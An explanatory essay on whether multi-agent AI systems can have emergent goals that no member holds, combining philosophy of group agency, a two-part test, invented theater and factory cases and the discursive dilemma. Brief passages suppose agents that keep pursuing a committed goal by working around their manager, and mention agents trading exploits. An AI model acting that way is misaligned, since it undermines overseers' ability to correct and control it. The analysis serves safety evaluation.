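# Whether a group of AI agents can have goals that none of its members holds

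## What it means for a group of AI agents to have its own goal

An AI agent is an AI system that chooses actions over many steps. Today it is usually a language model (a program that has learned from a huge body of text to produce text) with memory and tools, such as a web browser or the ability to run code. A person gives the agent a task, and the agent looks at the result of each action before choosing the next one.

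A multi-agent system is a group of AI agents whose actions affect one another, whether or not anyone built them to cooperate. Two companies' trading agents in the same market form one, and so does a team of coding agents working on the same program.

A group of AI agents has its own goal if it pursues something that none of its members pursues. People often say that a country wants a border moved or that a company wants a rival's customers, and often this is shorthand for what the people in charge want. Whether it is more than shorthand matters for AI agents because developers mostly test models one at a time. If a group can have a goal that its members lack, a developer could check every member, find nothing wrong, and still not know what the group will do. The Cooperative AI Foundation's *Lessons from Recent Multi-Agent Safety Incidents* says that current evaluations fail to measure what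 models can do, or tend to do, in groups.

A goal here is an outcome that a system steers toward, adjusting its behavior when circumstances change so that it can still reach that outcome. This definition does not require feelings or an inner life. A chess program has the goal of winning in this sense, since it answers each defense with a different attack. A stone rolling downhill does not have the goal of reaching the valley, because it stops at the first wall. Hammond, Chan and colleagues (2025) take a similar approach in *Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI*. Following the philosopher Daniel Dennett, they ascribe a goal to a system when doing so helps to predict what it does.

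Jørgensen, Weichwald and Hammond (2026), in *Causal Foundations of Collective Agency*, make the idea exact. They start with a utility function U, which assigns a number to each outcome, and a situation c, which includes how everyone else behaves. A policy s (a rule for choosing actions) is a best response in c if no alternative policy s′ does better on average:

E(U | s, c) ≥ E(U | s′, c) for every s′

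A system counts as an agent with utility function U if it plays a best response in every situation c, including situations nobody has observed. This definition is too broad on its own, because if U gives every outcome the same number, every policy is a best response and even a brick counts as an agent. Jørgensen and colleagues therefore call an agent non-trivial only if its behavior differs between at least two situations.

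### Four cases that look alike

A group may reliably bring about an outcome for different reasons. The simplest is that its members share a goal. *Safely scaling multi-agent teams with Claude Fable 5.2* (Zhang, Peng and colleagues, 2026) describes an experiment at the AI company Anthropic in which 1,000 agents, one lead and 999 helpers, took 28.7 hours to produce a proof of Fermat's Last Theorem that a computer can check step by step. The agents organized most of the work themselves, but they all started with the same list of 60 statements to prove, including the theorem, so the team had no goal that its members lacked.

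Sometimes a designer wants something from the whole system and gives each part a smaller job. Jørgensen and colleagues use the example of actor–critic methods, a standard way to train an AI system by reward. The actor chooses actions, and the critic predicts how much reward each action will bring. The actor aims to get high predictions from the critic, while the critic aims to predict accurately, whether the reward is high or low. Neither part aims to maximize reward, but the pair does, because the critic's predictions come to track reward and the actor seeks actions with high predictions. This goal is unsurprising, since the designer built the pair to get reward.

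Dividing up a goal in this way can also fail. Altmann, Schönberger and colleagues (2024), in *Emergence in Multi-Agent Systems*, trace the failure to two approximations. First, the designer must break the specification for the whole system into one per agent, which loses something, partly because each agent sees only its own surroundings. Second, each agent learns its own specification imperfectly. Even if every agent learned its part perfectly, the group could still violate the designer's original specification. In one of their simulated worlds, two agents must each reach a target on the far side of a narrow passage. Each earns 50 points for reaching the target and loses one for every step, and each trains without the other. They do noticeably worse when put together.

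That drop in performance is an unintended outcome, which results from many agents' actions without anything steering toward it. Traffic jams are a familiar example. *Worse Together* (Paliskara, Namchittai and colleagues, 2026) reports a case with language models, in which agents handled everyday tasks for simulated users, such as a group food order or a shared computing budget. In all four settings, the group did worse when each user had a separate agent than when one agent served everyone, though no agent was trying to make the group fail. Blocking agents from ordering until they had read their messages rescued more of the failed orders than simply running them again, so a small repair helped without having to overcome any resistance from the group. Much of what people call emergent behavior in AI is unintended in this way. Anthropic's *Patterns and problems in emerging multiagent systems*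 (2026) raises the possibility that harmless quirks in single agents compound into unwanted results across many, which could also happen without any group goal.

A group of AI agents has its own goal when it pursues a goal that none of its members holds. Hammond and colleagues imagine the moderation bots of a large social network. Each bot tries only to raise user engagement or to filter out content that people dislike, yet together the bots subtly and systematically shift users' political views. In this thought experiment, the shift could be an unintended outcome. More evidence would be needed to show that the bots, as a group, were steering users toward those views.

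### A two-part test

A group counts as having its own goal only if it steers toward an outcome that no member pursues individually, and keeps doing so when circumstances change.

In an invented case, a theater hands its program over to three AI agents. The scheduling agent tries to leave as few seats empty as possible, the pricing agent tries to bring in the most money, and the publicity agent tries to get the most clicks on its emails. After a year, eight in ten shows are musicals, although nobody asked for this.

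So far this could be an accident. The manager now bars musicals from weekend evenings, so the scheduling agent moves them to weekday afternoons. The pricing agent sees unsold afternoon seats and cuts the price. The publicity agent finds that cheap tickets get clicks and writes about little else. Within two months, musicals again make up eight shows in ten. The agents have reached the same result by different means, as they would if the group were steering toward it.

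The agents may be steering toward full seats, which was the scheduling agent's goal from the start, and staging musicals only because the town likes them. To check, the manager needs a situation in which filling the house no longer requires musicals. Suppose a famous actor joins the company and plays begin to sell equally well. If musicals then lose their share and no agent acts to restore it, they were only a means of filling seats. If their share climbs back to eight in ten anyway, the case meets the first condition. A single disturbance is rarely enough, because almost any outcome that survives one change fits several descriptions of the goal.

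For the second condition, the manager has to look at the agents one at a time. Reading their instructions isn't enough, because an agent can pick up leanings in training that no instruction mentions. A better check is to replace the other two agents with people or simple fixed rules, then offer the remaining agent a musical and a play that serve its own target equally well. If one agent keeps choosing the musical, the goal belonged to that agent, and if all three do, they shared a goal that nobody had noticed. A shared goal deserves particular attention because the members of an AI team are often copies of one model (all 1,000 agents that Zhang and colleagues ran were) and would have the same leanings. An agent may also show no preference on its own but adopt one after reading the others' messages. It then holds the goal for as long as the group lasts, so a check on isolated agents would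 miss it.

A group can pass both parts of the test even if a designer gave it the goal, as the actor–critic pair does. The test establishes that a group has a goal its members lack, regardless of where that goal came from. The origin is still important for safety, because a designer who chose the goal at least knows what to look for.

### What "no member holds it" can mean

Saying that a group has a goal none of its members holds can mean only that no member ranks the outcome first. For example, three friends who each want a different restaurant may settle on one that is everyone's second choice. None of them would have picked it alone, but the group's choice is easy to explain because all three wanted it to some degree.

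A much stronger claim is that no member wants the outcome at all, and each would be indifferent to it or avoid it if the choice were its own. The actor–critic pair is an example, since neither part has high reward itself as a goal.

The phrase can also mean that no member knows of the outcome, which is largely independent of whether any member wants it. The theater's agents might all read a monthly report showing that eight in ten productions are musicals and not care, while an agent that likes musicals might not know that the theater stages so many. Ignorance matters most to anyone trying to detect a group's goal from outside, because questioning the agents or reading their written reasoning won't reveal an outcome that none of them has noticed.

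Evidence for one of these meanings may not be evidence for another. For example, a vote that produces a compromise shows only that no member ranked the result first.

### How the question arose in AI

Engineers were building groups of simple machines with impressive collective results before language models could do much. In *Designing Collective Behavior in a Termite-Inspired Robot Construction Team* (2014), Werfel, Petersen and Nagpal describe small robots they built that work somewhat like termites. A user specifies a structure, and the robots build it brick by brick without central control, each responding to the bricks already in place. According to the Wyss Institute's *Robotic construction crew needs no foreman*, the robots recover from unexpected changes to the structure, and if one breaks, the others carry on. The group therefore keeps steering toward the specified structure when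 conditions change, and Hammond and colleagues cite the robots as a demonstration of emergent collective capabilities and goals.

The example seems to fail the second condition. A program turns the user's design into a map that shows the planned height of the stack of bricks at every site and the direction of travel between neighboring sites. Every robot gets this map at the start. A robot adds a brick only where the stack is lower than planned and the neighboring stacks meet conditions that keep the structure climbable. Werfel and colleagues prove that the procedure works for any number of robots, so a single robot would finish the whole building given enough time. Because every robot has the target, it looks much more like a shared goal than a goal of the team.

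In an important early work on AI services, Drexler (2019) expected advanced AI to take the form of many services with bounded tasks, such as translating, designing or predicting, and argued against the assumption that a system of capable agents must act as one big agent. There is no single correct way to add up the agents' utility functions, and agents that compete with or criticize one another need not maximize anything jointly. An outsider can also consult one agent and then its competitor, which would be impossible if the two were one agent. Drexler granted that evolutionary pressures can produce powerful agents from lesser systems, and called the unintended emergence of troublesome agent behavior a real concern. These arguments count against the claim that a group must have a goal of its own, but leave open whether it can have one.

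Hammond and colleagues took up that possibility in February 2025, in a survey of the risks from many AI agents interacting. They distinguish emergent capabilities from emergent goals. A termite colony can build a mound that no single termite could, which is an emergent capability. Modeling the colony as having the goal of building a mound may also predict its behavior very well, though it would be unreasonable to model a single termite that way. A group can gain a capability without gaining a goal. In one of their examples, a system can design dangerous compounds because it combines separate tools for planning research, predicting the properties of molecules and making chemicals, but a person who wanted such compounds could supply the goal. As a possible emergent goal, they suggest that agents which come to rely on one another might act to preserve the group even though none of them acts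 to preserve itself.

The survey described this as speculative. Emergent agency was the only risk it covered without a case study, and it reported no known example of collective agency among advanced agents such as those that run on language models. The survey dates from early 2025, before OpenAI agents traded exploits over a message board in 2026.

In the Google DeepMind report *From AGI to ASI*, Genewein, Franklin and colleagues (2026) include group agents among the ways AI might come to exceed large human organizations. Drawing on philosophical theories of group agency, they write that a fully automated corporation, for example, might have views of the world and motives distinct from those of the agents inside it. They say such groups could be designed or could emerge from a market in AI services. They report no experiment testing this possibility.

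Agent teams have grown very large. In September 2026, OpenAI's *On the Navier–Stokes Millennium Prize Problem* (2026) described a group of about 10,000 agents, running at the same time, that solved a famous problem about the equations of fluid flow. The solution came about 88 hours after the first agents started. In that time, the agents working on the problem sent 2.7 million messages, or between eight and nine a second, which is too many for a person to follow as they were sent. But the researchers had set the problem, so the team was pursuing a shared goal despite its size.

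## Philosophical arguments for and against goals that belong to a group

Philosophers argued about the aims of companies, courts and states long before teams of AI agents existed. When a company announces that it intends to leave a market, some philosophers take the statement literally, and others consider it a convenient way of talking about the people who run the company.

We can compare their views by applying them to the theater from the previous section. Suppose its scheduling, pricing and publicity agents have passed both parts of the test. Musicals returned to eight shows in ten even after plays began to sell equally well, and no agent prefers musicals, either alone or when working with the others. Suppose also that the agents share a planning file containing past sales and a template for the season. The template has a column for each agent, covering slot length, ticket price and email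 date respectively. Together the entries suit musicals and little else. Each agent changes only its own column, and when two settings would serve its target equally well, it picks the one that fits the other two columns. If the manager shortens the slots, the scheduling agent sees that the prices and email dates suit long shows and lengthens the slots again. No agent has noticed that the template amounts to a plan for musicals.

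### Three kinds of group attitude

People disagree partly because they mean different things when they say that a group believes or wants something. The philosopher Christian List distinguishes three meanings in *Three kinds of collective attitudes* (2014).

An aggregate attitude is a summary of the members' attitudes under some rule. In this sense, an electorate prefers a candidate if a majority of voters do, though a different voting rule might give a different answer. The summary can also come from people's actions. In the Iowa election market, a bet pays one dollar if a candidate wins, so a trader who thinks the chance of that is 60% will pay up to 60 cents for it. The market price summarizes the traders' beliefs. The members of such a group need not do anything together, or even know that they are a group. Porello (2017), in *Logics for Modelling Collective Attitudes*, gives an artificial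 example of three smoke sensors that share one fire alarm. If the alarm goes off when two of them detect smoke, the sensors have an aggregate "belief" that there is smoke, and they need no shared goal to have it.

A common attitude is one that every member holds, believes the others hold, believes the others believe the others hold, and so on. For example, a banknote keeps its value because people expect one another to accept it. A shared goal that everyone knows about is a common attitude.

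List also describes a false version, in which the members attribute to one another an attitude that none of them has. Students may each dislike heavy drinking, believe that the others are comfortable with it, and go on drinking. A team of AI agents could fall into the same pattern if each took the other agents' messages as a sign of what those agents wanted. No member would want the outcome, but it would rest on a mistake, and List expects such arrangements to be fragile once people publicly admit what they think.

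A corporate attitude belongs to the group as an agent in its own right. The members need not share it or know about it. For example, a state can act on information from its intelligence services that most citizens have never thought about.

None of the theater's agents has a preference about musicals, so the group has neither an aggregate nor a common preference for them. If the group wants musicals, the attitude has to be corporate. The four views below disagree about whether groups can have corporate attitudes.

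### Individualism

Lewis (1948), in *Collective Responsibility*, considered it especially certain that no one can be responsible, in the ethical sense, for the conduct of another. "Responsibility belongs essentially to the individual," he wrote. He was writing soon after the Second World War, when people were arguing over whether the German people as a whole were to blame for its atrocities. According to Fourie's (2026) summary in *A three-dimensional typology of agency for advanced AI systems*, Lewis thought that respect for the dignity of individuals requires accepting that only they act and answer for their actions. On this view, talk of a collective doing something is at most shorthand for many individual acts.

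Lewis was mainly concerned with blame, and one can agree with him and still think that groups have goals. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Collective Responsibility* separates two claims that skeptics make. One is that groups cannot be morally blameworthy. The other, which is the only one that matters for the theater, is that groups cannot form intentions and so cannot act as groups.

Anthony Quinton, whom List quotes, put that claim in its simplest form: saying that the working class is determined to resist a law means that all or most workers are. This account is true of aggregate attitudes but fits companies badly. A company can be determined to close a factory even when nearly everyone who works for the company would rather keep it open.

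Ludwig (2017), in *Do corporations have minds of their own?*, offers a better individualist account. Companies look most like agents because their goals seem to outlast the people who work there. Ludwig attributes this to the company's roles, which remain when people leave. Some things have a function only because people accept that they have it, as a piece of paper does when it serves as money. A role such as chief executive is similar, except that its holder performs the function partly by acting intentionally. When the chief executive signs a contract, the company has signed it, because people accept that this person's signature counts. On this account, a full description of the company mentions only people, their roles and what everyone accepts about those roles, so there is no need to suppose that the company has a mind of its own.

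On an individualist view, the theater's three agents edit three columns, and their edits together lead to musicals. "The theater wants musicals" would be poor shorthand for this, since no agent wants musicals and nobody in any role has accepted a policy of favoring them. An individualist would call the result an unintended outcome that happens to correct itself. Describing it this way doesn't make it any easier to get rid of, because if the manager shortens the slots, they will still become long again.

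### Shared intention

Other philosophers think that people can intend something together, and that this shared intention is more than the sum of their separate ones. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Collective Intentionality*, the main difficulty lies in the phrase "individuals as a group". The intention has to be more than a sum, but there seems to be no one except the individuals to have it.

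John Searle compared people in a park who run to a shelter when it starts to rain with dancers who make the same movements as part of an outdoor performance. He argued that the dancers differ because each has a "we-intention", an intention of the form "we are doing this". A we-intention cannot be broken down into "I" intentions plus beliefs about the others, but it is still a state of an individual.

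Michael Bratman thinks people can act together with only ordinary intentions, if those intentions connect in the right way. Two people paint a house together if each intends that they paint it, each fits their own plans to the other's, and both know all this. In *Planning for Collective Agency*, Butterfill (2016) calls this interconnected planning, because each person's plans concern the other's plans as well as the house. He contrasts it with parallel planning, in which each person plans everyone's actions. Copies of one AI model seem well suited to parallel planning, since each could work out the same plan for the whole team. But every copy's plan would then include the outcome, so the copies would share that goal.

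Raimo Tuomela gave more weight to organization. On his account, a group can adopt a goal when the members authorized to decide for it accept the goal on its behalf, and the rest go along. The deciding members may privately prefer something else.

Margaret Gilbert's account comes closest to allowing a goal that no member holds. In her view, people can jointly commit to pursuing something as a single body would by expressing to each other that they are ready to do so. None of them can then cancel the commitment alone, and if someone ignores it, the others have grounds to complain. Gilbert calls these people a plural subject, and she does not require each of them to have a matching personal intention. For example, a committee could be jointly committed to a policy that every member privately dislikes.

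So Gilbert allows a group goal that no member wants, but not one that no member knows about, because people have to take part in making the commitment. It is less clear whether the committee's goal would pass the two-part test. If its members work to carry out the policy and find new ways when the old ones fail, they hold the goal in the sense used here for as long as they act on the commitment, whatever they would prefer in private. The goal would belong to the committee alone only if each member did a fixed piece of the work without adjusting it to serve the policy.

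The theater has no intention to stage musicals under any of these four accounts, because its agents have no we-intention, no interlocking plans about musicals, no decision taken on the group's behalf and no joint commitment. This rules out a group goal only if a group agent must have a shared intention. Stoutland (2008), in *The Ontology of Social Agency*, distinguishes plural agents, such as the "they" who played a quartet or the "we" who moved a piano, from collective agents. The four accounts fit the quartet best. According to an overview titled *Group Agency*, most scholars think a group agent needs a group intention, but List and the philosopher Philip Pettit hold that a group agent can form without a joint intention.

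Pettit (2023), in *Five elements of group agency*, argues that a shared intention isn't enough for group agency either. Strangers on a beach who form a human chain to reach a struggling swimmer, a child, share an intention and act on it together. But the way the group is organized doesn't determine what it would have done if the child had been stuck on a crumbling cliff instead. We could only guess what helpful people would think of. A company or a church, by contrast, has procedures for working out what to do next when circumstances change.

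### Functionalism

Functionalists identify beliefs and desires by what they do. A belief is any state that tracks the environment, and a desire is any state that sets the target the system acts to reach. What the system is made of does not matter, so a brain, a computer or an office could have these states.

Peter French applied a similar idea to companies. As Fourie summarizes it, a company has an internal decision structure, made up of an organization chart and rules for what counts as a corporate decision. This structure turns the intentions and acts of many people into a decision of the company. Five directors might each vote for a merger for a different private reason, such as wanting to retire early, and the company would still have merged for the reason given under its procedures.

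List and Pettit gave the general theory in their book *Group Agency* (2011). On their account, an agent has

- states that represent how things are (beliefs),
- states that specify how it would like things to be (desires or goals), and
- a capacity to act on its environment so as to pursue the goals in line with the beliefs.

*A Constitutive Account Of Group Agency* (2016) describes these three conditions as necessary and jointly sufficient for agency. The book's first example is a robot that sets fallen objects upright. In Pettit's retelling, the robot scans a table for bottles lying on their sides and adjusts its approach and grip to the size, shape and position of each one. It is still an agent even if it occasionally knocks a bottle off the edge. A group meets the conditions if its members, records and procedures together do what the robot's sensors, target and arm do.

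List and Pettit then have to explain how a group's attitudes relate to those of its members. They accept that the group's attitudes supervene on what the members contribute, which means that the group's attitudes cannot change unless something about the members' contributions changes. The simplest version of this would work one proposition at a time. If G(p) is the group's attitude to a proposition p, and m₁(p) to mₙ(p) are the attitudes of its n members to that same proposition, then

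G(p) = f(m₁(p), …, mₙ(p))

for some rule f, such as majority vote. List and Pettit (2006), in *Group agency and supervenience*, argue that this cannot hold in general for a rational group. The group's attitude to p has to depend on the members' whole sets of attitudes, M₁ to Mₙ:

G(p) = F(M₁, …, Mₙ)

One argument for goals that belong to a group is based on theorems that grew out of the discursive dilemma, in which members whose individual views are consistent produce an inconsistent set of majority votes.

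Division of labor makes dependence "as a whole" easier to understand. Suppose two AI agents inspect a bridge. One estimates the weight of the traffic, the other estimates how much weight the cables can bear, and a simple program closes the bridge if the traffic estimate is larger. Neither agent has a view on whether the bridge is safe. If the cable agent lowers its estimate below the traffic estimate, the team starts treating the bridge as unsafe, though no member has changed its mind about the bridge's safety. Asking the agents whether the bridge is safe would therefore not help predict what the team will do.

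List compares this to the view, held by many philosophers, that a person's beliefs depend entirely on their neurons even though no single neuron has those beliefs. In *Group Agency and Artificial Intelligence*, List (2021) notes that in extreme cases a group may hold an attitude that none of its members shares. The theorems show that a group's attitude can differ from its members' attitudes to the same question, but they don't show that any actual group has a goal of its own. That depends on whether the group has states that function as goals.

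*Group doxastic rationality need not supervene on individual rationality* (2006), a reply to List and Pettit, questions whether they need even this much dependence on the members' attitudes. It suggests that a systematic feedback between the group's rationality and some of its members' behavioral dispositions is probably enough to remove the mystery from group agency. List's later paper also allows for contributions that aren't attitudes. The theater example relies on contributions of this kind, namely its agents' editing habits, because the agents have no beliefs or wishes that add up to a preference for musicals.

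With this allowance, functionalists can say that the theater has a goal. The sales record functions as its beliefs, the template functions as its target, and the agents' edits and bookings bring the season closer to the template. No agent holds the target. The manager could test this claim by erasing the template. If musicals still came back, the template did not set the target.

Pettit might still hesitate to call the theater a group agent of the kind people form. He argues that people form one only by intentionally going along with it. They may do so under pressure, as workers do when the alternative is starvation, but they have to foresee that they are contributing to what the group does. He contrasts this with ant colonies and beehives, which he calls organic agents. A colony survives changes in food, nest sites and enemies through insects whose behavior is more or less mechanical. Pettit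 doubts that people could form an agent in that way, because we treat whatever a person does for a group as an action they could be asked to justify. The theater's agents fall somewhere between his two categories, because they weigh their edits, unlike ants, but none of them knowingly takes part in a plan for musicals.

### List's comparison with artificial intelligence

List (2021) points out that companies and AI systems raise the same puzzle, since both can pursue goals and neither is human. He suggests that a group agent can be seen as a special case of AI whose hardware is social instead of electronic.

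List mostly compares human organizations with single AI systems, and a group of AI agents has features of both. He remarks that research on multi-agent systems has typically paid less attention to whether the whole system becomes an agent. He also notes that people make up a company, so its attitudes depend on theirs at every moment, whereas the designers of an AI system only cause it to be the way it is. AI agents make up their group as employees make up a company, and the designers are a further step away. The designers' intentions are therefore weak evidence of what the group is doing now.

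List's practical concern is responsibility. In 1987 the ferry *Herald of Free Enterprise* sank in the English Channel and almost two hundred people died. An inquiry found sloppiness at every level of the company, yet the courts found nobody responsible to a degree that seemed to match the harm. List argues that holding the company itself responsible could have closed this gap in responsibility, and that a similar gap could open when an AI system causes harm even though its makers and operators were all reasonably careful.

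### Interpretivism

Interpretivists consider something an agent if its behavior is, in Daniel Dennett's words, "usefully and voluminously predictable" from what he called the intentional stance. To take this stance, we assume that the system is roughly rational, work out what it would believe given what it can observe, suppose that it has certain goals, and predict that it will do what serves them. Interpretivists think there is no further fact to discover about whether the system is an agent. The method fails for a volcano, whose behavior physics predicts better. Deborah Tollefsen extended the approach to organizations.

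The best argument for interpretivism is that we all rely on it already. We can tell that a colleague wants a promotion without inspecting her brain. The method also works well on some groups. List observes that a profit-maximizing firm may fit the economist's model of a rational, self-interested agent better than any individual human does.

An interpretivist would test whether the theater group wants musicals by comparing two forecasters. The first assumes that it does, and so predicts that if the main stage closes for repairs, musicals will take over the small one. The second uses only sales figures and the agents' individual targets. If the first predicts better across many new situations, the interpretivist concludes that the group has the goal. The first forecaster must also do better than forecasters who assume the group has a different goal. For example, someone who assumed that the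 group wants long shows would have predicted everything so far, and only a season with a long play on offer would show which assumption is better.

List disagrees with Dennett and Tollefsen about what success in the contest means. They hold that being an agent consists in being interpretable as one, whereas List treats interpretability as good but fallible evidence that a system meets the conditions for agency. For example, if a producer who loves musicals secretly restored the template every night, the first forecaster would predict as well as before, but the goal would be the producer's. Jørgensen and colleagues' definition from the first section belongs to a causal version of interpretivism, in which having a goal also depends on how the system would act if someone intervened on its situation.

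### Too many agents

A common objection to functionalism and interpretivism is that they count too many things as agents. A thermostat, for example, registers the temperature and acts to bring it to a target. List accepts that thermostats may count as trivial agents, because his definition is deliberately minimal and has no moral implications. Pettit is slightly stricter and requires an agent to pursue its goal through more significant variation. A sunflower doesn't qualify because it copes with only one kind of change as it turns to follow the sun.

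List adds that the burden of proof is on those who claim that a group is an agent. We presume that a person is an agent even when they behave oddly, because of what we know about people in general. We don't presume this of groups, and the simplest explanation of a stampede is that many frightened individuals got in one another's way. Shea, in *Representation and Agency*, argues that in the case of AI, an agent should also have some unity of purpose. The theater would have trouble meeting this requirement, because its template gives it something like a single purpose when it chooses shows but no unity about anything else.

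Markets are a harder case than thermostats, because they can look rational without being agents. Suppose a bet on a candidate winning costs 60 cents and a bet on the candidate losing costs 30 cents. A trader can buy both for 90 cents and be sure of collecting a dollar. Traders will do this until the prices add up to a dollar, and then the market's "beliefs" are consistent. List treats this consistency as a byproduct of the traders' incentives and does not count the market as an agent. AI trading agents would produce the same consistency, so consistent apparent beliefs are weak evidence that a group has a goal. One would also need to find a target that the group acts to reach.

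### Members' actions as a complete explanation

The individualist can also object that a group goal explains nothing new. Manuel Velasquez, whose argument Fourie reports, held that actions always originate in a corporation's members, never in the corporation itself, which carries out and shapes what the members intend.

In an early reply, also called *Collective Responsibility*, Cooper (1968) imagines a schoolmaster who says that the Third Form is responsible for his gray hair. The schoolmaster may simply mean Johnny, Mike, Charlie and the rest. But people who hold a collective responsible often cannot name the individuals, and Cooper argues that even if they could, a statement about those individuals would not mean the same as the statement about the collective. This is right about many sentences, but it doesn't settle whether anything in the world corresponds to the extra meaning.

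List replies that we cannot make sense of how some organized groups behave without treating them as agents, and that when we need a property to explain something's behavior, we have a provisional reason to believe the property is real. Physicists believe in electromagnetic fields on the same grounds. The argument covers only groups whose behavior we cannot make sense of otherwise. Firms and states are plausible examples, but pedestrians on a street are not, and List also excludes workers who go on strike together.

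We may need a group-level explanation of what a large company does only because nobody can find out what ten thousand employees are thinking. This reason is weaker for a team of AI agents, because developers can often record everything the agents write and run them again under different conditions.

A better reason is that the group-level explanation may hold for many different arrangements of members. Dennett imagined Martians who could use physics alone to predict a stockbroker's every movement, including those of his fingers and vocal cords as he places an order by phone. They would still miss that many other motions would have placed the same order. Likewise, suppose musicals keep coming back after the manager replaces the pricing agent with a different model, then replaces the publicity agent, and then moves the records to new software. The explanation that the group steers toward musicals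 covers all of these cases, while a list of edits covers only one.

In the theater case, though, the individualist can answer that each agent breaks ties by fitting its column to the other two. This explanation is short, mentions no group goal, and still holds if any agent is replaced by another with the same habit. As long as it predicts what happens, List's argument gives little reason to add a group goal. The argument would give more reason if the group also restored musicals by means unrelated to the columns.

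### Groups without minds

According to Fourie, Velasquez later refined his objection by distinguishing intrinsic from "as-if" intentionality. He argued that people have intrinsic intentionality because their conscious minds literally contain beliefs and purposes, while companies have only as-if intentionality, which we ascribe to things by analogy or by legal convention.

List's definition does not require consciousness, so he can grant that companies lack it and still call them agents. Someone who thinks a goal has to be a conscious purpose will object. People have minds and a company arguably does not, which is a reason to credit only the company's members with goals. But if a group's members are language models, anyone who requires consciousness has to ask whether the members have it. Fourie cites Barandiaran and Almendros, who tie agency to the way living systems organize and maintain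 themselves, and who conclude that current language models are not agents. If they are right, neither the theater's group nor its three members have goals in the full sense, and the objection gives no reason to attribute goals to the members but not to the group.

### Disagreements about facts and about words

Suppose defenders of all four views read the theater's complete records. They would agree on every edit and booking, and they would agree that no agent prefers musicals. An individualist would call the pattern a self-correcting side effect, and Gilbert would say that nobody had committed to it. Dennett would call it a goal if the forecasts proved accurate. If they would all make the same predictions about next season, this part of their disagreement is about what the word "goal" means.

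The two sides would often make different predictions. Someone who thinks the group is really steering toward musicals should expect it to find other ways to get them when the usual ones are blocked, while someone who attributes the musicals to a habit of matching columns should expect them to disappear with the columns. The manager can find out who is right by giving the agents a planning system with no template.

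List and Dennett disagree partly about what "agent" means, but this disagreement too has testable consequences. If List is right to look for an inner state that serves as the group's target, then changing that state should change what the group pursues. Someone who predicts the group's behavior only by watching it would not know where to intervene.

Theorists of shared intention ask instead what the members know and have accepted. The answer affects what happens when the manager tells the agents about the musicals. Agents that had committed themselves to musicals might well carry on, or look for a way around her. Agents that had never noticed the pattern might drop it as soon as she asked, even though a season of rescheduling had not stopped it.

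Neither experiments nor an agreed definition of "goal" would settle Lewis's question about blame. Two people could agree on what the theater's agents will do next and on how to use the word "goal", and still disagree about who is to blame for what the agents do.

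## How voting on judgments can commit a group to what every member rejects

The idea that a group can hold views its members lack draws heavily on a puzzle about courts. The legal scholars Kornhauser and Sager noticed that a court can reach opposite verdicts depending on which questions its judges vote on. *Aggregating Sets of Judgments* (List and Pettit, 2002) uses Kornhauser and Sager's example of three judges who must decide whether a defendant is liable for breach of contract. Under the law, the defendant is liable if and only if there was a valid contract and the defendant broke it.

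| | Valid contract? | Contract broken? | Liable? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Judge 1 | yes | no | no |
| Judge 2 | no | yes | no |
| Judge 3 | yes | yes | yes |
| Majority | yes | yes | no |

Every judge applies the law correctly, but majorities find that there was a contract, that the defendant broke it, and that the defendant is not liable, a combination the law doesn't allow. The defendant has to pay if the judges vote on the two premises and draw the conclusion from the results, but goes free if they vote only on the verdict. Pettit named the general problem the discursive dilemma, because any group that takes positions on several connected questions can run into it.

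In the court, Judge 3 at least agrees with the verdict that follows from the premises. Majority voting on two premises can never lead an odd-numbered group to a conclusion that every member rejects. If every judge rejects liability, each rejects at least one premise, so one of the two premises must have a majority against it. With three premises, each premise can win a majority even though every member rejects the conclusion.

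### Three agents that stockpile against their own judgment

Suppose a factory leaves its purchasing to three AI agents. They must stockpile a certain chip if and only if its price will rise (p), it will keep in storage (q) and the factory can spare the cash (r).

| | p | q | r | Stockpile? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Agent A | no | yes | yes | no |
| Agent B | yes | no | yes | no |
| Agent C | yes | yes | no | no |
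| Majority | yes | yes | yes | no |

Each premise passes by two votes to one. If the agents vote on the premises and then apply the rule, the group stockpiles, though each agent alone would refuse. List and Pettit describe the same pattern among workers who own their company and must decide whether to give up a pay rise to buy a safety device. Majorities find the danger serious, the device effective and the loss of pay bearable, but all three workers reject the sacrifice.

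This may not be a malfunction, though it looks like one. Mongin (2008) points out in *Factoring out the impossibility of logical aggregation* that unanimity can be spurious, meaning that people agree on a conclusion for conflicting reasons. Agent A refuses because it thinks the price won't rise, but both of its colleagues think it will.

Whether the group should follow the premises depends on how reliable the agents are. Suppose each agent judges each premise correctly with probability a, independently of the others, and each premise is as likely to be true as false before anyone votes. In a 2–1 vote, one vote on each side cancels out, so the majority is right with probability a. All three premises then hold with probability a³, which exceeds one half when a is above about 0.79. If the agents are right 80% of the time, stockpiling is slightly more likely than not to be correct, even though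 all three reject it, but if they are right 75% of the time, it is probably a mistake.

### When the decision becomes a goal

A group's decision becomes a goal, in the sense used here, when the group treats it as settled and adjusts later choices to fit it. One vote followed by one order is not enough. List and Pettit give the example of a political party that announces in January that it will cut taxes and in June that it will spend more on defense. In September it has to decide whether to cut other spending. If the party has also promised not to borrow more, the three promises require those cuts. If a different third of the members voted against each promise, every member might oppose the cuts.

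In the factory, suppose the decision goes into a shared file as a target of 10,000 chips, and then the usual supplier runs out. A simple program takes the next supplier on a list, and the agents vote on whether it is reliable, whether its chips fit and whether its price is under the limit. If the supplier passes all three votes, the program places the order. When customs officers hold up the shipment, the program and the agents repeat these steps with another supplier. The group keeps moving toward the same outcome by different means, so it meets the first condition of the two-part test.

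The second condition is harder to meet. Like the members of Gilbert's committee, the agents hold the goal themselves if they start looking for ways to fill the warehouse instead of only answering factual questions. The program can't judge a supplier, so it couldn't change course sensibly without the agents' votes. This answers a critic who could say that the program holds the goal because it has the target.

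Even if the group passes both parts, the stockpile is probably only a means. All three agents may want the factory to run cheaply and disagree only about prices, storage and cash. The group would then have the same final aim as its members, and it would stop stockpiling as soon as two agents came to expect lower prices. The dilemma can give a group a plan that every member rejects, which is a weaker result than giving it a final aim they all reject.

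### The List–Pettit theorem

Majority voting is not the only cause of the trouble. List and Pettit proved that a large class of voting rules has the same problem. They consider a group of two or more members that must judge at least two propositions P and Q, as well as "P and Q" and the negation of "P and Q". They place three conditions on the aggregation rule, the procedure that turns the members' judgments into the group's:

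- Universal domain: the rule works for every possible combination of members' views, provided each member's own views are rational.
- Anonymity: if members swap views with one another, the result stays the same, so nobody's vote has special weight.
- Systematicity: the group's judgment on a proposition depends only on which members accept that proposition, and it depends on them in the same way for every proposition.

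A set of judgments is rational if it is complete (it includes each proposition or its negation), consistent (it never includes both) and deductively closed (it includes every proposition under discussion that follows from the others in the set). The theorem is that no rule can satisfy all three conditions on voting rules and always produce rational group judgments.

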